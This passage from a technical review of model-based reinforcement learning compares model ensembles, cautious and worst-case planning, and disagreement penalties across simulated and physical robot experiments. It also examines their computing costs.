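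The most informative baseline used the same kind of ensemble and the same continued training but chose plans by their average return. The others were a meta-learned policy with 1,500 times as much training and a policy trained against an adversary that disturbed the robot, with 2 or 20 times as much training.

Caution brought no benefit on the cart-pole and car tasks when the test environment resembled the training environments, and CARL (State) did slightly worse. It did comparatively better as the environments became less familiar. At the greatest car width, it was the only method that completed the turn, and the others hit the boundary in almost every episode. It dropped the balls less often than the averaging baseline at all six ball sizes. On the running robot, it had the fewest failures and reached a reward of about 1,400, versus nearly 1,200 for the averaging baseline. But with poles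 of length 1.5 or more, nearly every method failed in almost every episode, and CARL only delayed the failure.

CARL (Reward) was less reliable. It reached only about 750 on the running robot and dropped more balls than the averaging baseline. The advantage of CARL (State) may therefore come largely from its failure labels, which the averaging baseline didn't use. Extra caution could also make results worse. When CARL (State) used a warning threshold of 25% failure probability instead of 50%, the car often didn't turn and sometimes hit a different boundary.

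The experiment doesn't show that the ensemble's disagreement measured how unfamiliar the new environment was. Every network trained on episodes from all the environments, and none received the pole length as an input, so the length was a hidden variable, like the obstacles' velocities in Wang's navigation task. The networks may not have disagreed about its effect. The reported reward is also the best from any episode so far, which favours occasional successes.

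### Caution without training on varied environments

In *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, Radic Webster and Flach (2021) used the variance of the particles' predicted states as a sign that a plan is risky. They modified PETS to penalise plans in proportion to this variance. They divided the variance at each step by its usual value so that the planner wouldn't penalise later steps just for being harder to predict.

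The ensemble was trained on random cart-pole data that excluded all transitions with the pole tilted more than 6 degrees to one side. On average over three runs, the cart-pole spent less time in the excluded region and earned less reward with the penalty than without it. The models received no new data during the test.

The dynamics didn't change in this experiment, and the disagreement penalty would be a poor way to detect such a change. Disagreement between the networks can show that a state is new, but if the motor weakens while the pole is in a familiar position, the networks receive familiar inputs and still all predict the old outcome.

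Worst-case planning can avoid this problem by assuming a possible change in advance. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) start with an agent already trained with an ensemble in an unchanged simulator. As their planner simulates each step, it moves the predicted state a short distance in the direction that most lowers the estimated value. The planner then looks for actions that still do well. It also stops a rollout when the models disagree too much. Without this rule, the planner did worse than the original policy in a test on a robot arm.

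The experiments changed the mass and friction of a hopping robot and the damping and gear ratio of a robot arm, with five training runs for each robot. The worst-case planner lost less performance than the original policy in every test. Ordinary planning with the same ensemble also helped substantially on the arm, but it often did not help on the hopper, where the worst-case assumption accounted for the improvement.

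Herremans and colleagues chose by hand how far to move the predicted state. Too large a distance lowered the hopper's return. They raised the distance until they saw no further gain in robustness, so they probably tuned it on the kinds of change that appear in the results. A user who doesn't know what will change would have to guess the distance.

### How much of the gain comes from averaging

The experiments differ in whether training included the change and whether they compared the method with a single adapting dynamics model:

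| Experiment | Change included in training? | Single adapting model as a baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Rajeswaran and colleagues (EPOpt) | Yes, except in the mass test and the adaptation test | No |
| Nagabandi and colleagues (GrBAL) | Similar changes, but not the hardest tests | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues (CARL) | Similar changes, usually over a narrower range | No, only an adapting ensemble and an adapting policy |
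| Lee and colleagues | Similar changes over a narrower range | Yes |
| Radic Webster and Flach | No change in the dynamics | No |
| Herremans and colleagues | No | No |
| Iten and colleagues | Agents kept learning during the change | No, only an ensemble that kept all its data |
| Yang and colleagues | Agents kept learning during the change | Yes, in every comparison |

EPOpt is the only experiment in which averaging clearly explains a large gain, and its training simulators covered the range of the tests. Even there, a single model that adapted during the test might have recovered much of the difference. In CARL, both the cautious planner and its main baseline used an ensemble, so the gain came from the risk rule, the failure labels or both. The forgetting experiments changed which data the agent kept, but not the number of models.

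A real-world test in *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) also favours adaptation when training covered too narrow a range of conditions. A walking robot's policy, trained in randomised simulations of ordinary conditions, failed all five trials with a 15 kg load and all five on an oiled surface. The researchers then collected about 30 minutes of data in each condition, used the data to adapt a learned dynamics model, and retrained the policy in that model. The robot then succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil. Only the adapted policy had data from the new conditions, so the test shows the value of those data. It doesn't show whether a particular way of combining models helps.

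None of these experiments compares averaging, worst-case planning and online adaptation on the same changed robot. The three methods would probably be useful at different times. Immediately after a change, the agent has no new data, so it depends on the variation its models already cover and on how cautiously it plans. GrBAL adapts using less than a second of experience, so averaging has little time to make a difference on a robot that can stumble and recover. If the robot can break in that second, preparing for the change matters more than adapting quickly.

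## Results on physical robots

Most of the experiments so far ran in simulators, where a programmer wrote the true dynamics and a crash does no damage. Even the fusion results came from a simulated tokamak. A physical robot has friction, sensor noise and delays that no programmer specified, and collecting an hour of data takes an hour of running the machine.

### The Mini Wheelbot

*The Mini Wheelbot* (Hose, Weisgerber and Trimpe, 2025) describes a robot designed for testing learning algorithms. It is 13 cm tall, weighs 0.69 kg and balances on a single driving wheel. A second wheel, at right angles to the first, speeds up or slows down to keep the robot from tipping sideways. The robot can stand up by itself after a fall. Steering is difficult because neither wheel turns the robot directly when it is perfectly balanced, so a controller has to use gyroscopic effects. The controller also has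 little time to correct a mistake, because a weight balanced at half the robot's height would double its tilt in a little under 60 ms, and the wheel sensors' readings can reach the control software 10 ms late.

Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Learning to Race in Minutes*, trained a policy to drive this robot around a fixed track as fast as possible. They used Infoprop, which stops simulated rollouts when the ensemble's uncertainty becomes too large. The policy receives the robot's estimated state and the positions of the next 30 points on the track, and it sets the motor torques directly. The reward favours speed and penalises leaving the centre line, with an extra penalty for crashing or leaving the track. Training went as follows:

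1. A person drove the robot around the track for one minute with a joystick and an existing controller.
2. A workstation sent the recorded data to a computing cluster.
3. The cluster trained the dynamics model and improved the policy on many simulated rollouts in parallel.
4. The robot drove with the new policy, and the process returned to step 2 with the new data.

The model predicts the next *estimated* state from a short history of estimates and torques, so it learns the quirks of the state estimator as well as those of the robot. It doesn't have to learn the track, because the program computes the robot's view of it from the known layout.

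Subhasish and colleagues report one continuous training run. The robot learned to take corners within five minutes of driving, completed its first lap after six, and reached its best performance after 11. By then it averaged 0.5 m/s with a peak of 0.97 m/s, while the joystick-driven controller had averaged 0.15 m/s with a peak of 0.33 m/s. The learned policy lets the robot slip in fast corners, and this slipping is hard to reproduce in a simulator based on equations.

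Frauenknecht and colleagues describe the slower controller as a nonlinear MPC baseline, but it is a neural network trained to imitate nonlinear MPC. It was designed to follow a person's speed and direction commands, and nobody had designed a racing controller for this robot before. The threefold gain in speed therefore shows that the robot can go much faster than anyone had driven it, but not that a learned model is better than equations for racing, because the older controller wasn't designed to minimise lap time.

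Subhasish and colleagues don't report how often the policy sets new torques. The onboard computer sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. In *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (2025), a nonlinear MPC for the same robot plans in 20 ms steps. If the policy also used 20 ms steps, 11 minutes would give 33,000 transitions, about a third as many as in the smallest D4RL locomotion datasets.

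Infoprop's stopping rule may explain why the robot drove cautiously at first. Rollouts into fast corners would have stopped early until the robot had some experience of those corners, and the policy could then learn from longer rollouts. But the study has no run with a single network, or with the ensemble and no stopping rule, so this explanation is untested.

### Walking robots trained from recordings

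The Mini Wheelbot ran each new policy, so the next round of data could expose the model's mistakes. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, had no such correction because they trained walking policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and Unitree G1, a humanoid, entirely from fixed recordings. They used the dynamics model RWM-U. In the tests described earlier, the disagreement among its ensemble members ranked errors well but greatly understated their size. Each rollout follows the average prediction of the five members for up to 100 steps, or two seconds, and a disagreement penalty with weight $\lambda$ lowers the reward.

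Policy training used 4,096 simulated robots, each taking 100 steps per round, for up to 2,500 rounds. The total is up to about a billion simulated steps, or a thousand for each transition in a dataset of one million. With this much training in the model, the optimiser is likely to find the model's errors.

To collect real data, Li and colleagues let ANYmal D walk around with an existing policy. A program gave it random speed commands and rejected any that would take it out of a safe area. An hour of walking yielded about 200,000 transitions. They then mixed real data with recordings from a physics simulator and tested the resulting policies on the robot:

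| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The best mixture clearly improved on the policy that had collected the data, which scored 0.79. A policy trained without a learned model, in a carefully tuned simulator, scored 0.88. That score differs from the best mixture's by 0.03, which is no larger than the spread reported for the best mixture's score.

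Adding more real data made the policies worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the real robot rarely did anything risky and so gave the model few failures to learn from. The real recordings also lack the ground-contact labels that the model needs to predict rewards accurately. The last two rows are hard to interpret because they use more real transitions than the 200,000 or so that Li and colleagues describe collecting. The best policy got 80% of its data from a physics simulator, so the experiment shows that adding an hour of real walking to simulated data can help, but not that real data alone would be enough.

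Li and colleagues also varied the penalty on the real robots. With $\lambda=0.2$, the robots had unstable gaits and often collided with things, although the model had predicted high rewards. With $\lambda=2$, they stood still or barely moved. With $\lambda=1$, they walked well. This is the most direct hardware evidence in these studies that a disagreement penalty reduces model exploitation, because the penalty's strength was the only intended difference. Li and colleagues describe these outcomes without giving scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

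*Beyond Domain Randomization* reports a similar pattern. A moderate penalty raised a walking robot's success rate on a slippery surface by 16 percentage points over no penalty, but a penalty ten times as strong lowered performance on that surface and under a heavy load. Rollout length had a larger effect. With 1,000-step rollouts, success on the slippery surface fell from 93.6% to 12.6%. Percentages this precise require many more trials than the five per condition on the real robot, so these results probably come from simulation.

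The useful range for $\lambda$ is narrow. In simulation, Li and colleagues found that values up to 0.5 were too weak and values from 2 upwards were too strong. The right value also depends on how disagreement is measured. Singh (2026) notes in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* that the published formula uses the variance between ensemble members, while the released code uses the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the variance is 0.01, so with the same $\lambda$ the formula gives a penalty one tenth as large as the code does. Anyone who trains a new model may have to find a new $\lambda$, and a wrong value can make a physical robot fall.

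### The comparison with one network in simulation

Li and colleagues compared RWM-U with a single network only in simulation. For the single network, they ran the same policy-learning algorithm without an ensemble or a penalty on ANYmal D, the humanoid and a robot arm that had to reach a target. On the walking tasks, the policies exploited the network's errors, and the robots fell or collided. On the arm task, the problem was milder when the data covered enough situations.

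This comparison removed the ensemble and the penalty together, because the penalty depends on differences between the members' predictions and a single network has no other members. The tests of $\lambda$ help to separate their effects. An ensemble with a weak penalty also produced policies that failed, so averaging the predictions of five members was not enough by itself, and the penalty was probably more important than the averaging. Each rollout used the average of the members' predicted states, so the planner, unlike TS∞, never averaged a policy's return over the models.

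Whether a robot walks can also depend on the quality of the trained model. Singh trained policies inside the released RWM-U model and many other models, then tested them in a separate physics simulation of ANYmal D. The released model produced walking policies, but every model that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. This is unsurprising, because Singh's main training set had only 7,991 transitions from the released recording, compared with the 6 million that Li and colleagues list for their model.

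The amount of data less easily explains the results of a second test. Singh made 18 copies of the released model and trained them a little further on data from the test simulation. All 18 predicted that simulation more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed. Twenty additional training steps at the original learning rate were enough to cause this. A difference between one single-network model and one ensemble could therefore come from the particular training run rather than the number of networks. Singh built the test simulation by hand and used no physical robot, so policies might fail less often on the real ANYmal D.

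### Seeking uncertainty, then avoiding it

A robot can also use disagreement between networks to choose which data to collect. In *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2023), Kim, Mun and colleagues used five networks first to explore and then to drive cautiously. The networks predict changes in a vehicle's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning. A form of MPC then compares 5,000 random action sequences every tenth of a second.

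During exploration, the planner receives a bonus for disagreement. If member $b$ of $B$ predicts the distribution $p_b$, and $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, then the bonus is proportional to

$$D=H\Big(\frac1B\sum_b p_b\Big)-\frac1B\sum_b H(p_b).$$

If all five members predict the same distribution, the two terms are equal and the bonus is zero, so the planner doesn't favor actions just because their outcomes are noisy.

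Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated Land Rover over 300 rounds of about 30 seconds each, or 2.5 hours of driving. They then used the resulting models to drive around a track with sharp corners. The models trained with the disagreement bonus completed the most laps. With a bonus for total uncertainty, which includes noise, performance improved at first but declined after 100 rounds. A planner that looked only one step ahead for new information never completed a lap. These results support separating model disagreement from noise, but every method used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) later applied ensemble disagreement to exploration with soft robots.

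For cautious driving, the planner penalises total uncertainty, because a bump with unpredictable effects is dangerous even if more data wouldn't make it predictable. It also adds a large fixed penalty wherever the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. On simulated rough ground, a planner without either penalty drove over large bumps and overturned. Its peak roll rate was 2.46 radians per second. The first penalty alone reduced this to 2.06, and adding the fixed penalty reduced it to 1.56. All the planners used the same ensemble, so the improvement came from the penalties.

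Kim and colleagues also drove real off-road vehicles with the cautious controller, using a laser scanner to map the terrain. Their paper gives no measurements from these drives, so the drives show only that the controller can run on a real vehicle.

### What is missing from the hardware tests

A policy that works on a physical robot has coped with real noise and delay, whereas a simulator can test only the noise and delays that someone thought to include. The Mini Wheelbot's policy had to balance the robot using imperfect state estimates and motors whose torque isn't perfectly smooth. If the learned model had been badly wrong about the effects of these imperfections, the robot would probably have fallen.

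None of the three studies reports a run of the same system with a single model on hardware:

| System | Use of disagreement | Comparison on hardware | Comparison with one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini Wheelbot | Stops rollouts | Older controller driven by joystick | None |
| RWM-U | Lowers the reward | Different penalties and data, and two other policies | In simulation, without the penalty |
| Kim and colleagues | Exploration bonus, then penalty | No measurements reported | None |

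PILCO averaged over its posterior when it learned to control a real cart-pole, but the test that discarded the posterior's variance took place in simulation.

Comparisons in simulation can overstate or understate how much an ensemble would help on a real robot. Real robots have hidden variables, such as motor temperature or joint wear, which can make disagreement among the ensemble's members less informative than in simulation. But simulated data may cover more situations than a real robot can safely try, which leaves fewer gaps in a single network for the planner to exploit.

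The Mini Wheelbot might have learned to race with one network, since each round of driving gave it new data to correct the model. The single training run also leaves the method's reliability unknown, because a method that works only one time in five could still have succeeded on that run.

These questions would take little driving time to answer. At 11 minutes per run, five runs each with a single network, an ensemble without the stopping rule, and the full method would take 2 hours and 45 minutes, plus the time on the cluster. The walking robots would need a three-way comparison between one network, five networks without a penalty, and five with one. Singh's results suggest training several models for each version. The robot would be most likely to fall with the single network or the unpenalised ensemble, so the test could damage an expensive machine.

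## Measured and calculated computing costs

When a planner controls a moving robot, it has to average over models in the time between two actions, unless the program does most of the computation in advance. A simulator can be paused while the planner runs. The running time depends on the hardware, but the amount of computation is easy to count.

### Model evaluations in one decision

One *model evaluation* passes one state and one action through one network. If the cross-entropy method runs $I$ rounds of $C$ candidate plans, and each plan has $P$ particles and a horizon of $H$ steps, one decision takes

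$$I\times C\times P\times H$$

evaluations. As an illustration, five rounds of 400 plans with 20 particles and a 25-step horizon take one million. With a single deterministic model, one rollout per plan is enough, and the total drops to 50,000.

The actual settings of PETS are similar. Chua and colleagues used five networks and 20 particles throughout, and their test of the search method used five rounds of 500 plans. At these settings, each step of the horizon adds 50,000 evaluations, so a 25-step horizon would take 1.25 million. In DPETS, a variant of PETS by Huang and colleagues, the horizon ranged from 25 to 90 steps depending on the task.

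Most of the PETS networks had three layers of 500 units, so evaluating one takes roughly half a million multiplications. Chua and colleagues consider fewer than 20 decisions per second undesirable for a robot, so each decision should take at most 50 ms. A million evaluations in that time would require about ten trillion multiplications per second.

A graphics processor can move all 8,000 particles in a round forward in parallel because they don't affect one another. Only the 25 steps in each round and the five rounds must run in sequence, which makes 125 stages of 0.4 ms each. As long as the processor has spare capacity, using 20 particles per plan may take little more time than using one, but doubling the horizon doubles the number of stages.

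### What a larger ensemble costs

A larger ensemble takes more training and memory, but it doesn't necessarily slow down planning. If a planner divides each plan's 20 particles among the networks, the total stays at one million evaluations for any number of networks. With more than 20 networks, some have no particle for a given plan. If each network uses 20 particles for every plan, five networks take five million evaluations and 100 networks take 100 million.

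Measuring disagreement removes part of the saving, because it requires every network's prediction for the same state and action. In NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues simulate 100 rollouts at a time regardless of ensemble size, and each rollout follows one network. But the rule that cuts rollouts off requires predictions from all 100 networks at every step. Ni and colleagues call the time this takes negligible, because the computation runs in parallel on a graphics processor.

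Their networks are small, which helps. For halfcheetah, each has about 130,000 weights, so all 128 networks they train fit in less than 70 MB. A hundred copies of a world model with a billion weights would take 400 GB at the same precision.

Keeping one network for a whole rollout, as TS∞ does, can also save computation. The networks in *Learning a model is paramount for sample efficiency in reinforcement learning control* (2023) have an internal memory of past inputs. Switching networks at every step would require running all of them at every step to keep their memories up to date. Staying with one network divides the computation for rollouts by the number of networks, and the results of the two methods didn't differ significantly.

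The number of networks worth training depends on what the model is for. NEUBAY, which trains a complete policy on long rollouts, scored clearly higher with 100 networks than with five. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses its dynamics model to help learn a representation. One network did worse than three, but three, five and seven performed about equally well on four tasks, so the method uses three.

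### How the other methods scale

Training a Gaussian process on ten times as many transitions takes 1,000 times as much computation and 100 times as much memory. For a million transitions, the matrix of kernel values would have $10^{12}$ entries and fill 8 TB. In the tests by Chua and colleagues, a Gaussian process with moment matching did slightly better than PETS on the cart-pole, but it was infeasible to run on the three larger tasks. A neural network also takes longer to train on more data, but the time for one prediction stays the same.

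Posterior sampling solves one planning problem for each model it draws. MPC-PSRL draws a model once per episode and plans with it at every step. If it simulates each plan once, the illustrative search takes 50,000 evaluations per decision, or 50 million over an episode of 1,000 steps. Averaging each plan over 20 particles would raise the total for the episode to 1 billion.

Bayes-adaptive search has to update beliefs and build a tree. For every new state in the tree, BA-MCTS needs a prediction from each of the 6 to 13 ensemble members, both to update their weights and to calculate the penalty. Chen and colleagues limit the computation by searching at only 10% of the simulated states, with 50 simulations per search. Each round of training still requires 235,000 searches and nearly 12 million simulations, because it starts 50,000 rollouts with 47 steps per rollout.

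### Training times for BA-MCTS

Chen and colleagues measured training times on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, with three runs for each. Their server had 40 Intel Xeon processors and four Tesla V100 graphics processors. Averaged over the datasets, the results are:

| Version | Training time | Time per round | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, no search | 4.1 hours | 26 seconds | 71.1 |
| Weights and search | 41.0 hours | 184 seconds | 74.5 |
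| Weights and search, policy imitates the search | 29.4 hours | 202 seconds | 74.6 |

The search multiplied the average training time by ten and raised the score by 3.4 points. Part of the extra time came from more rounds of training, since the version with search always ran 800 rounds and the one without ran 200 to 1,000. Each round also took about seven times as long with search. Training with search took longer on datasets with longer rollouts, at 13 to 22 hours for rollouts of at most ten steps and 33 to 77 hours for those of 20 steps or more.

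The benefit of the search varied a lot between datasets. On halfcheetah-medium, it raised the training time from 1.9 to 15.3 hours and the score from 56.5 to 75.8. On walker2d-medium-replay, it raised the training time from 8 to 77 hours, but the score fell slightly, from 97.5 to 95.1. The comparison doesn't show what the version without search could have scored with ten times the training time, for instance by using a larger ensemble.

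### Sharing most of the network

Ensemble members can share most of their layers. In RWM-U, 89% of each member's parameters are shared by all members, so an ensemble of five would have $0.89+5\times0.11=1.44$ times as many parameters as one network, instead of five times as many.

The members also make more of the same errors than fully separate networks do, so in Singh's tests their spread understated the error by more. The saving is easier to justify when the planner needs only an average or a rough ranking of uncertainty than when it uses the spread as a safety margin.

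### Dropout

Dropout can produce many different predictions from one network, so using it instead of an ensemble of five could in principle reduce training computation by about 80%. It doesn't reduce the number of evaluations during planning, because each pattern of switched-off units still needs its own forward pass.

DPETS doesn't make this saving, since it adds dropout to an ensemble of five networks. On most tasks, each network uses four dropout patterns per plan, for a total of 20 particles, the same as in PETS. Training takes more computation than in PETS because each network processes an example with three or four patterns and predicts two steps ahead, which makes six to eight passes instead of one. Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on a computer with an RTX 3070 Ti graphics processor but report no running times.

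The DPETS results suggest that using dropout that takes little compute can lose a lot of performance. On the hopper, DPETS reached an average maximum return of 3,428 with its fixed pool of dropout patterns and 1,968 with ordinary dropout, over three runs each. Deep PILCO, which uses dropout in a single network, failed on five of the six benchmark tasks. It also lacks MPC and assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, so dropout may not be the main reason it failed.

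### Replacing samples with a formula

MoCA, Sharma and Precup's method, calculates the expected value of the next state without sampling. With $M$ bumps in the value function and $d$ state variables, one calculation takes on the order of $Md^3$ operations. This falls to $Md$ if the model ignores correlations between variables, as it did in their experiments. Evaluating the value function at a single sampled state also takes about $Md$ operations, yet on the pendulum MoCA led to better control than 16 samples did.

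Merging the ensemble into one Gaussian loses any separate groups of predictions. On the pendulum, the size of the predicted spread was still about right, since about 68% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation, as expected for a Gaussian.

The number of bumps is a more serious limit. The cart-pole has five observed values, so its 256 bumps work out to about three per dimension. At the same density, the 17 state variables of halfcheetah would need $3^{17}$ bumps, or about 129 million. Sharma and Precup suggest applying the formula in a compressed representation of the state, but they haven't tried this. They don't report running times.

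### Doing the work in advance

A trained policy chooses an action with one pass through its own network, without evaluating the dynamics model. BA-MCTS and NEUBAY both work this way after training.

Training a policy in advance can require fewer model evaluations than planning at each decision, even if the policy is used for only a few episodes. For halfcheetah-medium, the version of BA-MCTS without search trained for 300 rounds, each with 50,000 six-step rollouts and 12 models. This comes to $50{,}000\times6\times12\times300$, or about 1.1 billion model evaluations. A planner that uses a million evaluations per decision would reach that number in about 1,080 decisions, slightly more than one episode. The count leaves out 300,000 updates to the policy and value networks, which probably took most of the 1.9 hours of training.

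*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training times for a million steps on halfcheetah, with all methods run on the same hardware. MR.Q, an agent that acts without MPC, took 10 hours, or 16 hours with ten value functions. MRS.Q, a version with MPC and ten value functions, took 53 hours, so planning accounted for most of the added time. However, a policy that acts without planning may achieve a lower return than a planner.

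MR.Q, which acts without MPC, had a return of 12,939, about 12% below MRS.Q's 14,649. On a four-legged robot, the difference was only 4% and within the margin of error. More computation could also make the agent worse, as adding MPC to MR.Q reduced its average return on halfcheetah to 4,544.

A policy also usually needs more training if the reward changes, while an MPC planner can use the same dynamics model with the new reward. Policy training can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy. Chua and colleagues tried to train a policy by passing gradients through their ensemble, but this didn't produce an effective algorithm, possibly because the gradients became chaotic.

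Policy training can avoid the extra computation of an ensemble by using a single dynamics model with a smoothed value function, as in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*.

### An ensemble against one model with the same budget

None of these savings shows that an ensemble is the best use of a given amount of computation. A planner that can afford 5,000 rollouts per decision could score 1,000 plans with each of five models, or 5,000 plans with one. The earlier example, in which the plans' true returns and the models' errors both have variance 1, gives these average true returns for the chosen plan:

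| Use of 5,000 rollouts | True return |
|---|---|
| One model, 5,000 plans | 2.60 |
| Five models with independent errors, 1,000 plans | 2.96 |
| Five models with error correlation 0.8, 1,000 plans | 2.39 |

The ensemble and the longer search do equally well when the correlation is about 0.44. Wang and Singh's results implied correlations of about 0.65 and 0.7 for separately trained models, which would favour the longer search. But those correlations are for errors in predicted states, not returns. The example also overstates the benefit of the longer search, because it assumes the 4,000 extra plans are as varied as the first 1,000. In practice, many would be near copies.

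The same computing budget could also train one larger network. Five networks have about as many weights as one network 2.2 times as wide. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) made this kind of comparison for value networks, using agents tested on Atari games. An ensemble of five used 8.11 times as much computation as the original agent, BBF, and a scaled-up single network used 14.03 times as much, so the budgets weren't equal. The paper leaves open whether ensembles would improve agents with learned dynamics models.

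Chen and colleagues also ran Sampled EfficientZero, which combines tree search with a single learned model. It took 89 hours on average, more than twice as long as BA-MCTS, and performed much worse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one model instead of several, because Sampled EfficientZero learns its model and policy at the same time, which is probably harder with a fixed dataset.

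The pushing task of Lu and colleagues comes closest to an equal planning budget, because the single model had three times as many samples as the ensemble of three. The single model's success rate was still 2.7 points lower, but the ensemble took more computation to train, and its disagreement penalty may explain some or all of the difference.
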